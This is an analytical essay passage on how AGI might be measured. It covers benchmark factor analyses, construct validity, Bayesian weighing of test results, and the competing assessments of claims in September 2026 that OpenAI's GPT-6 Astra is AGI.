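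Krakauer also examined what remained after removing the first component from the five benchmarks. Seven of the ten correlations became negative, which Krakauer takes as a sign of specialisation hidden beneath the general factor. Most of this follows from arithmetic, though. When five tests have nearly equal weights, their remaining scores must add up to about zero, so the remaining correlations must average about −0.25. Krakauer's average was −0.24. Some tests still went together, which is more interesting. Models that did unusually well in competition mathematics also tended to do so in graduate-level science (a correlation of 0.59), and the same was true of school arithmetic and short programming tasks (0.53).

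### One number for every model

If one factor explains most of the variation, we might as well give each model a single number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Most models had taken only a few of the benchmarks, so the 1,324 available scores filled less than a fifth of the table. To fill the gaps, they estimated a capability for each model and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark, using

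expected score = S(slope × (capability − difficulty)),

where S is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. In their results, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 1.60 and a slope of 2, GPT-4 would therefore score 50% and GPT-5 about 89%.

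This works quite well for a method that gives each model one number. It accounts for an average of 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results, and 71% on those with more than 25. Its errors follow a pattern, with Claude models doing better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Ho and colleagues write that a single number can't fully describe AI capabilities, and that they chose one mainly for simplicity.

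Epoch AI, the research group behind most of this work, publishes the results as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which it says combined 41 benchmarks by June 2026. The scale has no maximum and no human reference point. Epoch AI set it by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 150. The index is useful for following progress over years in which single benchmarks saturate, but it would be a poor basis for judging whether a system is AGI. Epoch AI warns that a model's score can change when new data about *other* models are added, that very specialised models may score low, and that developers can still raise their scores by optimising for the benchmarks. The choice of benchmarks also sets their weights. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that arbitrarily splitting one benchmark into two would in effect count it twice.

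*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the nonprofit research institute Ai2, analysed the answers of 100 models to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. Its method estimates several abilities at once, without using any information about what each benchmark was for. It found two main dimensions, general reasoning and safety. Benchmarks of broad knowledge, graduate-level science, mathematics and following instructions all correlated with the reasoning dimension, at between 0.70 and 0.97.

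Much benchmark testing is redundant. Ai2 found that a well-chosen 10% of the questions ranked the models nearly the same way. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* mentions a 2025 study by Kipnis and colleagues that cut six benchmarks from 28,632 questions to less than 3% of that total. Shorter tests are cheaper to run, but Ai2 points out that someone could use the same analysis to remove the most informative safety questions and leave a test that an unsafe model would pass. Anyone who can shorten an AGI battery after seeing the results could rig it in the same way.

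A finding of one or two dimensions applies to the benchmarks and models studied, not to AI in general. Ai2 chose six reasoning benchmarks and ten safety benchmarks, and says a different selection could produce different dimensions. The models in its analysis all date from before April 2025.

### Why do the scores rise together?

Among children aged four to sixteen, shoe size and vocabulary correlate strongly because both increase with age, not because they depend on the same ability. Similarly, newer AI models usually have more computing power and better training data than older ones, so they do better at almost everything.

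Krakauer's data allow a rough estimate of this effect. Release date alone accounted for 47% to 72% of the variation in each benchmark. Two benchmarks at those extremes would correlate at about 0.58 (the square root of 0.47 × 0.72) even if they had nothing else in common. After Krakauer removed the time trend, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77% and every correlation was still positive, so release date explains only part of the agreement. Epoch AI, which found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, also warns about comparing models from very different years.

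Size has much the same effect as age. Kearns argues that the dominant factor in earlier studies was often a stand-in for the number of parameters in a model. When Kearns included size in a statistical analysis, the dominant factor disappeared and the analysis fitted the scores better. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, size explained only about a quarter of the variation in general ability. But two models of the same size can differ in how much text their developers trained them on and how carefully they chose it, and more text or better-chosen text also raises most scores at once.

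*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two explanations for the remaining correlation between benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but companies pay to improve each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

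The article's main evidence for the contingent world is a second, much smaller component, which it calls "Claudiness". Models that score high on it are good at long tasks on a computer but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five are all versions of Claude. This fits Anthropic's focus on programming. Epoch AI does not consider the component very strong evidence, since it is only borderline significant.

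A better way to tell the two worlds apart would be to give models an unusual task that nobody had trained them for and check whether the general factor predicted their scores. ARC-AGI-3 was close to such a test when it was new. Models that had done very well on ARC-AGI-2 did badly on the new games, as we would expect in a contingent world. But Epoch AI suspects that benchmarks attract attention because the best models do badly on them, so famous examples like this one may exaggerate how separate the abilities are.

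In a deep world, we could use a single good test of one demanding ability to estimate the others. In a contingent world, this would work only while companies kept improving the abilities together, and a company could make the estimates unreliable by concentrating on the test.

### A common factor without general intelligence

Even a perfect common factor would not show that any system had reached human level. Correlations depend on how models differ from one another, and they ignore how high or low the scores are. Consider three invented models:

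| | Mathematics | Reading | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 40% | 50% | 1% |
| Model 2 | 60% | 70% | 2% |
| Model 3 | 80% | 90% | 3% |

The three tests correlate perfectly, so one factor explains all the variation. Yet even the best model remembers almost nothing.

In psychology, a general factor is a pattern in the scores of a population, and people at every level of ability contribute to it. Ilić and Gignac describe a 2024 proposal by Gignac and Eva Szodorai to use "artificial general intelligence" for such a pattern rather than for a level of ability. Under that definition, a group of weak models could show AGI. This use is coherent, but the term means something very different in most arguments about whether AGI has arrived, and evidence for AGI in one sense is not evidence for it in the other. Ilić and Gignac call their own factor "artificial general ability", partly because they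 think their tests were too narrow to justify the stronger term.

People don't fit well on the models' scale either. Most adults find the original ARC-AGI puzzles easy and would do badly on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The language models of early 2024 did worse than the average adult on the puzzles and better on GPQA. To explain both results, a single scale would have to place the average adult both above and below those models.

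The general factor may also leave out the ability that a system lacks. If nine of ten tests were perfectly correlated and the tenth were unrelated to them, one factor would explain 90% of the variation but contain no information about the tenth test. If that test measured long-term memory, a model could have the highest general factor score ever recorded and still be unable to learn anything from one day to the next.

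Factor analysis can miss abilities that models lack. If every model scores zero on a test, as GPT-4 and GPT-5 both did for memory storage in Hendrycks and colleagues' battery, the scores don't vary, so they can't correlate with anything. Often there is no test for the missing ability. The database Ilić and Gignac used, for example, had no tests of vision, short-term memory or speed. People mostly built benchmarks for what language models could nearly do, so a factor based on those benchmarks will make the models look more complete than they are.

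One way around this is to measure what each question requires instead of how models differ. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), by Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, does this with 18 rubrics for rating a question's demands, such as how much logical reasoning or specialist knowledge it takes. *Scales++* (2025), which uses most of the same scales, had GPT-4o rate every question from 0 to 5 on each. A model's level on a scale is roughly the demand at which it fails half the time. That level doesn't depend on which other models took the test, and the scale doesn't saturate, because testers can always add more demanding questions.

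The group's *ADELE technical blog* argues that factor studies contradict one another because they don't meet the method's preconditions, such as a set of tests covering nearly all the relevant abilities. It cites as an example a 2023 study by Ryan Burnell (later the lead author of DeepMind's ten-faculty framework) that found three factors where Ilić found one. Unlike factor studies, demand scales don't depend on a particular group of models, but they still depend on somebody's list of abilities. The 16 scales in *Scales++* include attention, spatial reasoning and understanding other minds, but not long-term memory.

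### Does a test measure what its name suggests?

*Construct validity* is how well a test measures what people claim it measures. The construct is something we can't observe directly, such as mathematical ability or general intelligence. Kearns explains two traditional checks. Tests of the same construct should agree with one another (convergent validity), and they should agree less with tests of other things (discriminant validity). If scores on one mathematics test predict history scores as well as they predict scores on other mathematics tests, we have little reason to speak of a separate mathematical ability.

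AI benchmarks in the same category tend to correlate strongly, but so do benchmarks in different categories, though somewhat less. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as programming, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones. In Ilić and Gignac's data, a test of algebra and statistics correlated at 0.80 with a test of European history but only at 0.63 with a test of elementary mathematics. The elementary test had only 41 questions, which probably lowered its correlations somewhat, but the result still weakens the case for reporting mathematics and history as separate entries in a profile.

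BenchMIRT found a clearer case of a misleading name in BBQ, a benchmark of social bias that developers usually group with safety tests. In one question, a grandfather and grandson try to book a taxi, and the model must avoid assuming which of them struggles with the app. BBQ scores correlated at 0.85 with general reasoning and hardly at all with safety. A model can do badly because it loses track of who did what, without being especially prejudiced.

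Few benchmark designers check for such problems. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of the concepts they defined were contested. Only 53% gave evidence that the benchmark was valid, and only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. These percentages are approximate because the reviewers sometimes disagreed on how to classify a paper and the review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing them at a conference.

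The review gives an example of how people can use a valid test to support an invalid claim. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, a generally valid test of school mathematics. But treating a high score as evidence of general logical reasoning is a mistake, because the problems also require reading comprehension and models have probably seen some of them in training. Claims about AGI extrapolate much further, from a handful of benchmarks to the whole range of human cognition.

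### One measure or one method

The psychologists Thomas Cook and Donald Campbell used the term *mono-operation bias* for the mistake of resting a broad concept on a single measure. *Threats to Construct Validity* explains the danger, which is that one measure covers only part of the concept. A single criterion for AGI runs this risk almost by design. Rediscovering relativity would reveal a lot about scientific imagination and very little about social understanding. (Usage varies. Conjointly's *Research Methods Knowledge Base* reserves the term for studies that try only one version of a treatment.)

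Supporters of single criteria can reply that one task may draw on many abilities, as several days of unfamiliar office work would in Ng's test. This reduces the problem, although a system might still make up for missing abilities by being very strong in others. Cotra would reply instead that if we care about the self-sufficiency of machines for its own sake, there is no broader concept that the measure could fail to capture. But this reply works only for people who no longer use the criterion as evidence of general intelligence.

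Relying on one measure can also make better measures look bad. Howard (1981), in *On Validity*, discusses studies in which people's self-reports seemed inaccurate when checked against a single measure of their behaviour. When researchers used several measures as the standard, the self-reports turned out to be more valid than the behavioural measure. AI researchers can make the same mistake when they judge other measures by how well they match one respected benchmark, as Fourati did with ARC-AGI-2.

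Batteries avoid mono-operation bias but often have a related problem, *mono-method bias*, which comes from measuring everything in the same way. Of the benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed, 81% relied at least partly on exact matches with a stored answer, and fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. Scores on different benchmarks may therefore agree partly because the tests all reward skill at short, self-contained questions with known answers. A battery of such tests can cover fifty subjects without measuring the abilities a system needs for a month of work with no answer key.

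Bean and colleagues advise designers to measure the parts of a complex ability separately. A battery meant to detect AGI would also benefit from tests that existing scores predict poorly and that vary in method as well as subject. For example, testing whether a system can still use what it was taught a month earlier would add more information than another ten exams.

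## What counts as evidence under each approach?

Passing a defining test settles whether a system is AGI, and people can then argue only about whether the testers ran it properly. Passing an indicating test changes the odds. How much it changes them depends on how often a system *without* general intelligence would get the same result. Bayes' rule gives the exact relationship:

odds after = odds before × P(result | AGI) / P(result | not AGI).

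Suppose we think a new system has a 10% chance of being AGI under some definition, or odds of 1 to 9. If an AGI would pass an easy test 90% of the time and any other system would pass it 30% of the time, a pass triples the odds to 3 to 9, or 25%. If an AGI would pass a hard test, perhaps something like rediscovering relativity, only half the time, but other systems would pass it only 1% of the time, a pass multiplies the original odds by 50.

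| Result | Odds multiplied by | Probability of AGI afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Passes one easy test | 3 | 25% |
| Passes five independent easy tests | 243 | 96% |
| Passes five easy tests that move together | 3 | 25% |
| Passes four of five independent easy tests | 11.6 | 56% |
| Passes three of five independent easy tests | 0.55 | 6% |
| Fails one easy test | 0.14 | 1.6% |
| Passes the hard test | 50 | 85% |
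| Fails the hard test | 0.51 | 5% |

Five easy tests can be better evidence than one hard test, but only if they are independent. If every system that passes one of them also passes the rest, the other four add no evidence. Scores on real benchmarks tend to rise and fall together, so a real battery falls between full independence and complete overlap. Suppose that a system without general intelligence has a 30% chance of passing the first test but, having passed it, a 70% chance of passing each of the others, because the same practice helps with all of them. If an AGI has a 90% chance of passing each test, five passes raise the probability that a system is an AGI from 10% to about 48%.

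These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Two people can agree on all the scores and still disagree about how easily a system without general intelligence could have achieved them.

### Near misses and failures

A system that just misses the threshold of a defining test is not AGI, but a near miss on indicating tests can still count in a system's favour. In the example, four passes out of five raise the probability of AGI from 10% to 56%. With two failures out of five, it is only 6%, because an AGI would rarely fail two easy tests.

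Failing the hard test only halves the original 10%, since even an AGI would fail it half the time. Failing an easy test is much stronger evidence against AGI, so it makes sense for sceptics to look for simple things that a system can't do. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can't. Someone would probably find them whether or not Astra is AGI, because he set no limit on the search. If an AGI failed one easy task in a hundred, critics who tried 300 such tasks would find at least one failure about 95% of the time.

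Reporting only successes is just as misleading. If a company runs the five independent easy tests and reveals only that its system passed at least one, that should raise our 10% estimate only to about 12%, because a system without general intelligence would pass at least one 83% of the time.

Passing a test can also be necessary for AGI without being sufficient. If every AGI would pass the easy test, failing it would rule out AGI, but passing it would raise the probability only to 27%. ARC Prize treats its ARC-AGI-3 games roughly this way, since it expects a future AGI to solve them in the standard setup but doesn't regard a near-perfect score as proof of AGI. Astra scored 62.7% in that setup, and whether this fails the necessary condition depends on what "solve" means. It can't reasonably mean scoring 100%, because an average person scores far lower.

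### What Brockman and Huang claimed

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, told journalists it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he expected Astra, its predecessor or its successor to cross "most people's AGI threshold".

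This criterion is odd because it depends on what people think as well as on what a system can do. Turing thought it absurd to use an opinion poll to settle whether machines think. Earlier in the same interview, Brockman had praised Turing for replacing a vague question with a definite test. Brockman also said OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise as the arrival of AGI, but "it hasn't played out like that at all".

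On 6 September, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". According to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), he credited Astra, noted that OpenAI had trained it on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, and promised 400,000 more. Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February.

We can assess Huang's statement as evidence just as we would a test result. An expert's statement is informative if the expert would probably not have made it if it were false. Huang had reasons to make the announcement whether or not it was true, and TechSpot (2026) pointed out that this was his second declaration of AGI that year, on different grounds. If AGI had already arrived by March, when he made the first declaration, Astra can't have been its arrival. None of this shows that he was wrong, but his statement should hardly change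 anyone's estimate of whether AGI has arrived.

Others close to the result were more cautious. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's official account listed benchmark scores without using the term AGI, and that Mike Knoop, co-founder of ARC Prize, wrote that the evidence was not yet sufficient. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", though he also thought it was "sort of" here, or at least close.

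### Astra's results outside ARC-AGI

The AGI Society, a research association with its own conference and journal, tried to supply the missing tests. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (10 September 2026) found that neither Huang nor Brockman had specified a definition, test or threshold. The Next Web reports that Brockman did use OpenAI's phrase about systems "generally smarter than humans". But that phrase contains no threshold either, and Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, asked in Information Age which humans it referred to and what the systems would be smarter at.

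The AGI Society compared Astra's published results with decades of proposed tests, including the Turing test, the coffee test, Nilsson's employment test and the ten tasks in Marcus and Brundage's bet. It concluded that no test for AGI is generally accepted, and that nobody had tested Astra on some of the proposed abilities.

To pass the Lovelace Test, one of the older proposals, a machine must produce something its designers can't explain from how they designed it. This was a sensible requirement when people wrote every rule in a program. Passing is much weaker evidence now, because the designers of a large neural network can't fully explain even its ordinary answers.

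OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives scores on several dozen benchmarks. The table includes some of the strongest and weakest, each with the best score OpenAI listed for another company's model.

| Benchmark | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Best listed rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics) | 97.6% | 83.0% | 90.2% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 96.0% | 94.6% | 95.3% |
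| OSWorld 2.0 (using a computer) | 72.6% | 65.7% | 70.2% |
| Agents' Last Exam (using a computer) | 59.3% | 53.6% | 55.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding) | 57.9% | 37.3% | 55.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools (expert questions) | 57.2% | – | 65.0% |
| AutomationBench (professional work) | 41.4% | 18.1% | 31.4% |

Astra's scores alone can't show that it is superb at mathematics and mediocre at office work, because the tests differ in difficulty and OpenAI gives no human results for comparison. Most people would score close to zero on FrontierMath Tier 4. Astra's 41.4% on AutomationBench is a serious weakness if skilled office staff would get 90%, but a strength if they would get 30%. Without a human baseline, a low score shows that the system has room to improve, but not that it falls short of human ability.

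OpenAI published results on which Astra lost to a rival, so it did not report only the successes. But for each benchmark it reported the best score from any level of reasoning effort, which makes a model look somewhat better than fixing one level in advance would.

### Whose results count?

Within days of the claims, OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a question about the equations for fluid flow. It then used Astra, a less capable model, to put the proof into formal language and verify it. The AGI Society uses this case to argue that one system does not necessarily have all the abilities that several systems have shown between them. Someone who claims that Astra is AGI can therefore cite its verification of the proof, but not the internal model's discovery of it.

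Pooling results from different systems can reverse the verdict. Five narrow systems could each pass a different one of the five easy tests and fail the other four. Their combined successes would match the record of a system with a 96% chance of being AGI, although each system's own record implies a chance of about 0.01%.

The AGI Society's own table sometimes relies on evidence from earlier models. Its entry for Astra on the Turing test is "Prior GPT evidence". Inferring a newer model's abilities from an older one in the same family is much safer than combining evidence from unrelated systems, but the inference can still be wrong. In Jones and Bergen's experiments, GPT-5 fooled interrogators less often than GPT-4.5 had, although GPT-5's games were longer.

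People can also combine results from one model under different conditions. The consultancy Forrester declared that Astra is AGI, though "just barely competent", by criteria Forrester had published in August 2025. One criterion was building tools, and Forrester cited the software libraries that Astra wrote for itself while playing ARC-AGI-3. Astra did this in ARC Prize's separate trial with a code interpreter, not in the official runs, and ARC Prize warned that the trial's results reflect the model and its tools together.

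Forrester deserves credit for writing down its criteria thirteen months earlier. But its first stage of AGI requires effective work only within a specific domain under close supervision, which most people would not call general. The stage also includes carrying out related tasks over several days, and Forrester's post contains no evidence that Astra can do that.

The boundary of a system is not always obvious, however. In their newsletter AI Snake Oil, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2025) imagined a more competent version of OpenAI's o3 model. Language models were poor at chess, but this one could download a chess engine and play better than any person. If the rules allow tools, a system can succeed by using another system's ability, and it seems fair to count that ability if it finds and uses the tool without help.

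### Later assessments

Researchers still disagreed after more time had passed. For *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, published on 17 September, Musser interviewed several researchers who had worked on AGI before the companies adopted the term. Ben Goertzel, an AGI pioneer, had been using Astra and said that it only did things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. The lack of a creative spark is a reason to doubt that Astra is AGI, but being limited to what Goertzel can do is not, because a system that could do everything he can would be generally intelligent by almost any standard.

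Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objected to how models learn. He said a truly intelligent system would learn and reason better than a person after reading far less. By contrast, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models, because mastering language requires broad knowledge of the world and makes an unlimited range of tasks possible. He calls language "AGI-complete". Like Hofstadter's premise about chess, this assumes that only a general system could succeed, and it needs the same kind of support. Musser notes that the premise doesn't hold for people, who can lose their language through brain damage and still do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that language and reasoning are not separate in these models.

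Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported on 8 October that independent researchers and benchmark designers blamed heavy prompt optimisation for Astra's record scores. That explanation doesn't fit ARC-AGI-3 well, because the gap between Astra's two scores there came from general memory settings. By early December, models from Google and Anthropic had nearly matched Astra's higher score, which made its result look less exceptional but did not settle whether any of the three models is AGI.

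### The case that current models qualify

The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at UC San Diego had argued in *Nature* earlier in 2026, before Astra, that AGI already existed. (One of them, Leon Bergen, is not the Bergen who ran the Turing tests.) Erika Johnson, who summarised the article for the university, explains that they reject a single definitive test and look for three tiers of increasingly demanding evidence:

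1. basic literacy and adequate conversation, roughly at the level of the Turing test;
2. gold medals at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning;
3. revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

Chen and colleagues think the leading models have reached the first two tiers. They don't require the third for general intelligence, because hardly any people reach it and we don't conclude that the rest lack general intelligence. For similar reasons, they don't require perfection, mastery of every subject or a body. Models invent facts, but people also have false memories. Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and his physical limitations did not make him less intelligent.

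This is a good argument against standards that no human could meet, but the tiers may provide less evidence than they seem to. If every system that reaches the second tier has also reached the first, the first adds no evidence, and the strength of the evidence depends on how easily a system without general intelligence could reach the second. The requirement of competent practical reasoning should exclude the medal-winning systems with uneven abilities that Hassabis complained about, but it is the vaguest part of the tier.

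Chen and colleagues say we judge other people's intelligence in the same way, but with people we start out nearly certain. Someone who is 99% sure that a stranger has general intelligence will be 99.7% sure after the stranger passes the easy test, so almost all of that confidence came before the test. We also know from long experience that a person who can solve physics problems can almost always remember yesterday's conversation, and we have no such experience with machines. We can therefore use the same definition of general intelligence for people and machines but need different evidence to apply it.

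*From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (Subasioglu and Subasioglu, 2025), which now responds to Chen and colleagues, makes two further objections. A series of tests can be no more valid than the tests in it, and each score reflects both a system's capacity to learn and its exposure to the material. We don't call people unintelligent for failing an exam in a subject they never studied. Similarly, a model may fail because it lacks an ability or because its training data lacked the topic, and it may pass because it had seen the answers.

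They are right that a score alone can't separate these causes, though designers can reduce the problem by inventing unfamiliar tasks. Their main example, the very low scores of earlier models on ARC-AGI-2, is now dated because the best models have since nearly mastered that benchmark.

### The demand for reliability

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus answer Chen and colleagues more directly in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, accusing them of redefining AGI. They say the term originally meant robust and flexible ability across many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that people have since weakened it to mean high scores on benchmarks. They think a general intelligence would presumably do well on benchmarks, but that no amount of benchmark success is enough to establish general intelligence. They also want to see a system perform consistently when conditions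 change.

Quattrociocchi and two co-authors take part of their evidence from medicine. They cite a 2025 study in which models still gave accurate answers when important information was missing, but became unstable after small changes to the questions. A good result on the original questions was therefore poor evidence of how the models would do in a clinic. They also point to small effects on the economy, including an estimate that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. This is much weaker evidence, because businesses can take years to adopt a technology that already works.

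They also distinguish what a system does from how it does it. Researchers trained pigeons to pick out photographs that contained people, and the birds succeeded with pictures they had never seen, but nobody inferred that pigeons could reason abstractly about people. In an experiment on judging news sources, language models often reached the same ratings as human evaluators but used different criteria. When there was little evidence, people often withheld judgement, while the models gave confident answers.

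The experiment shows a difference in behaviour, since a test that rewarded people for admitting uncertainty would have detected it. It is harder to see what would count as evidence if the process itself had to be right. Brockman declined to discuss Astra's architecture, and even ARC Prize can't read the reasoning that Astra carries from one move to the next. Under Marcus's bet with Brundage, success at tasks also counts as strong evidence of generality, whatever process produced it. On the most charitable reading, Quattrociocchi and colleagues would accept behaviour as evidence if it were varied and reliable enough, but their essay doesn't specify how varied or reliable it would have to be.

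Some of their claims about current systems were also out of date within the year. They played down AI's mathematical results as fast recombination of known techniques, sometimes on problems that were merely obscure. But the Navier–Stokes problem was not obscure, and OpenAI reports that Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 186, where the recent bound was 240. These results weaken their claim about creativity in mathematics, but have little bearing on whether a system is reliable at other things.

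### Is AGI a milestone at all?

Kapoor and Narayanan reject the assumption, shared by most of the other positions, that AGI is an event worth detecting. They contrast AGI with the first nuclear weapon, which nobody could fail to notice and which changed the world at once. They argue that no particular level of ability has special significance, and that the effects of AGI will depend on decades of adoption by businesses and institutions. If they are right, there is no definite event for an indicating test to detect.

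They sort definitions into three kinds and find a serious flaw in each:

- Definitions based on *impact*, such as outperforming people at most economically valuable work, describe the state of the world and not a system. Whether AI can replace a medical researcher depends partly on whether we let it experiment on people.
- Definitions based on a system's *internal workings* are very hard to test, because we can't easily observe whether it understands or plans as people do.
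- Definitions based on *behaviour*, usually on benchmarks, encourage developers to raise scores without making the system more useful.

They conclude that people could recognise AGI only in retrospect, and that a company's declaration would be "not an actionable event". Events in September gave this view some support. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reported that investors didn't care, although they may not have believed Huang, or may have expected the news. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for extreme caution and a slower pace of development because of the state of safety research. His argument did not depend on Astra being AGI.

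But a declaration of AGI matters if people have agreed that it will. Until April 2026, a finding of AGI would have changed what OpenAI and Microsoft owed each other under their contract. Kapoor and Narayanan could answer that the companies were wise to remove that clause. Kapoor and Narayanan also accept that self-improving AI could cause a sudden acceleration, and they want early warning of it. But they point out that AGI and self-improvement could each exist without the other, so they would need to test for self-improvement rather than AGI.

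### One claim under five definitions

The disagreement over definitions is easiest to see when the facts stay the same. Aguilera Briones used sources from 2024 and 2025 to judge one claim under five families of definition. The claim was that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks.

| What the definition counts | Example | Verdict on the claim |
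|---|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | "Better than people at most cognitive tasks" | Can be AGI, if the chosen tasks are broad enough |
| Replacing paid work | OpenAI's charter | Undecided without evidence from the labour market |
| Position on a scale of levels | DeepMind's Levels of AGI | "Emerging", below the usual idea of AGI |
| Profile of mental abilities | Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains | Not AGI |
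| Efficiency at learning new skills | ARC-AGI | Not AGI |

A sixth position, that AGI has no single proper definition, refuses to give a verdict.

The only definition that could support the claim was the one Aguilera Briones rated worst for settling public disputes, because whoever makes the claim can choose the tasks. That doesn't make the claim false. Aguilera Briones accepts that the reply about doing most of an adult's paid work has force, but treats it as an argument for choosing one definition over another, which its supporters should make openly.

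Aguilera Briones selected the definitions, wrote the claim and did all the scoring, so the table is one person's analysis and not a measurement. The definitions still gave conflicting verdicts under a different grouping, but Aguilera Briones designed both groupings. Even so, the basic finding is easy to check, because anyone can read the definitions and see that they count different things.

The verdicts also depend on when they were made. Aguilera Briones cites a best competition score of 24% on ARC-AGI-2, and Astra's score of 95.0% removes that reason for the last "not AGI" verdict, though ARC Prize still withholds the label. The verdict from the profile of mental abilities might also change if someone graded newer models on it. New evidence can therefore change the answer under each definition without making the definitions agree.

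The amount of evidence needed depends on how people will use the answer. Aguilera Briones chose standards for public verdicts, and points out that a rule for triggering safety measures can reasonably allow more false alarms. If a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent $10 million of damage if the system were AGI, it is worth taking whenever the probability of AGI is above 10%. The 25% probability that follows from one easy pass would therefore be enough. People would want stronger evidence before paying out billions of dollars under a contract.
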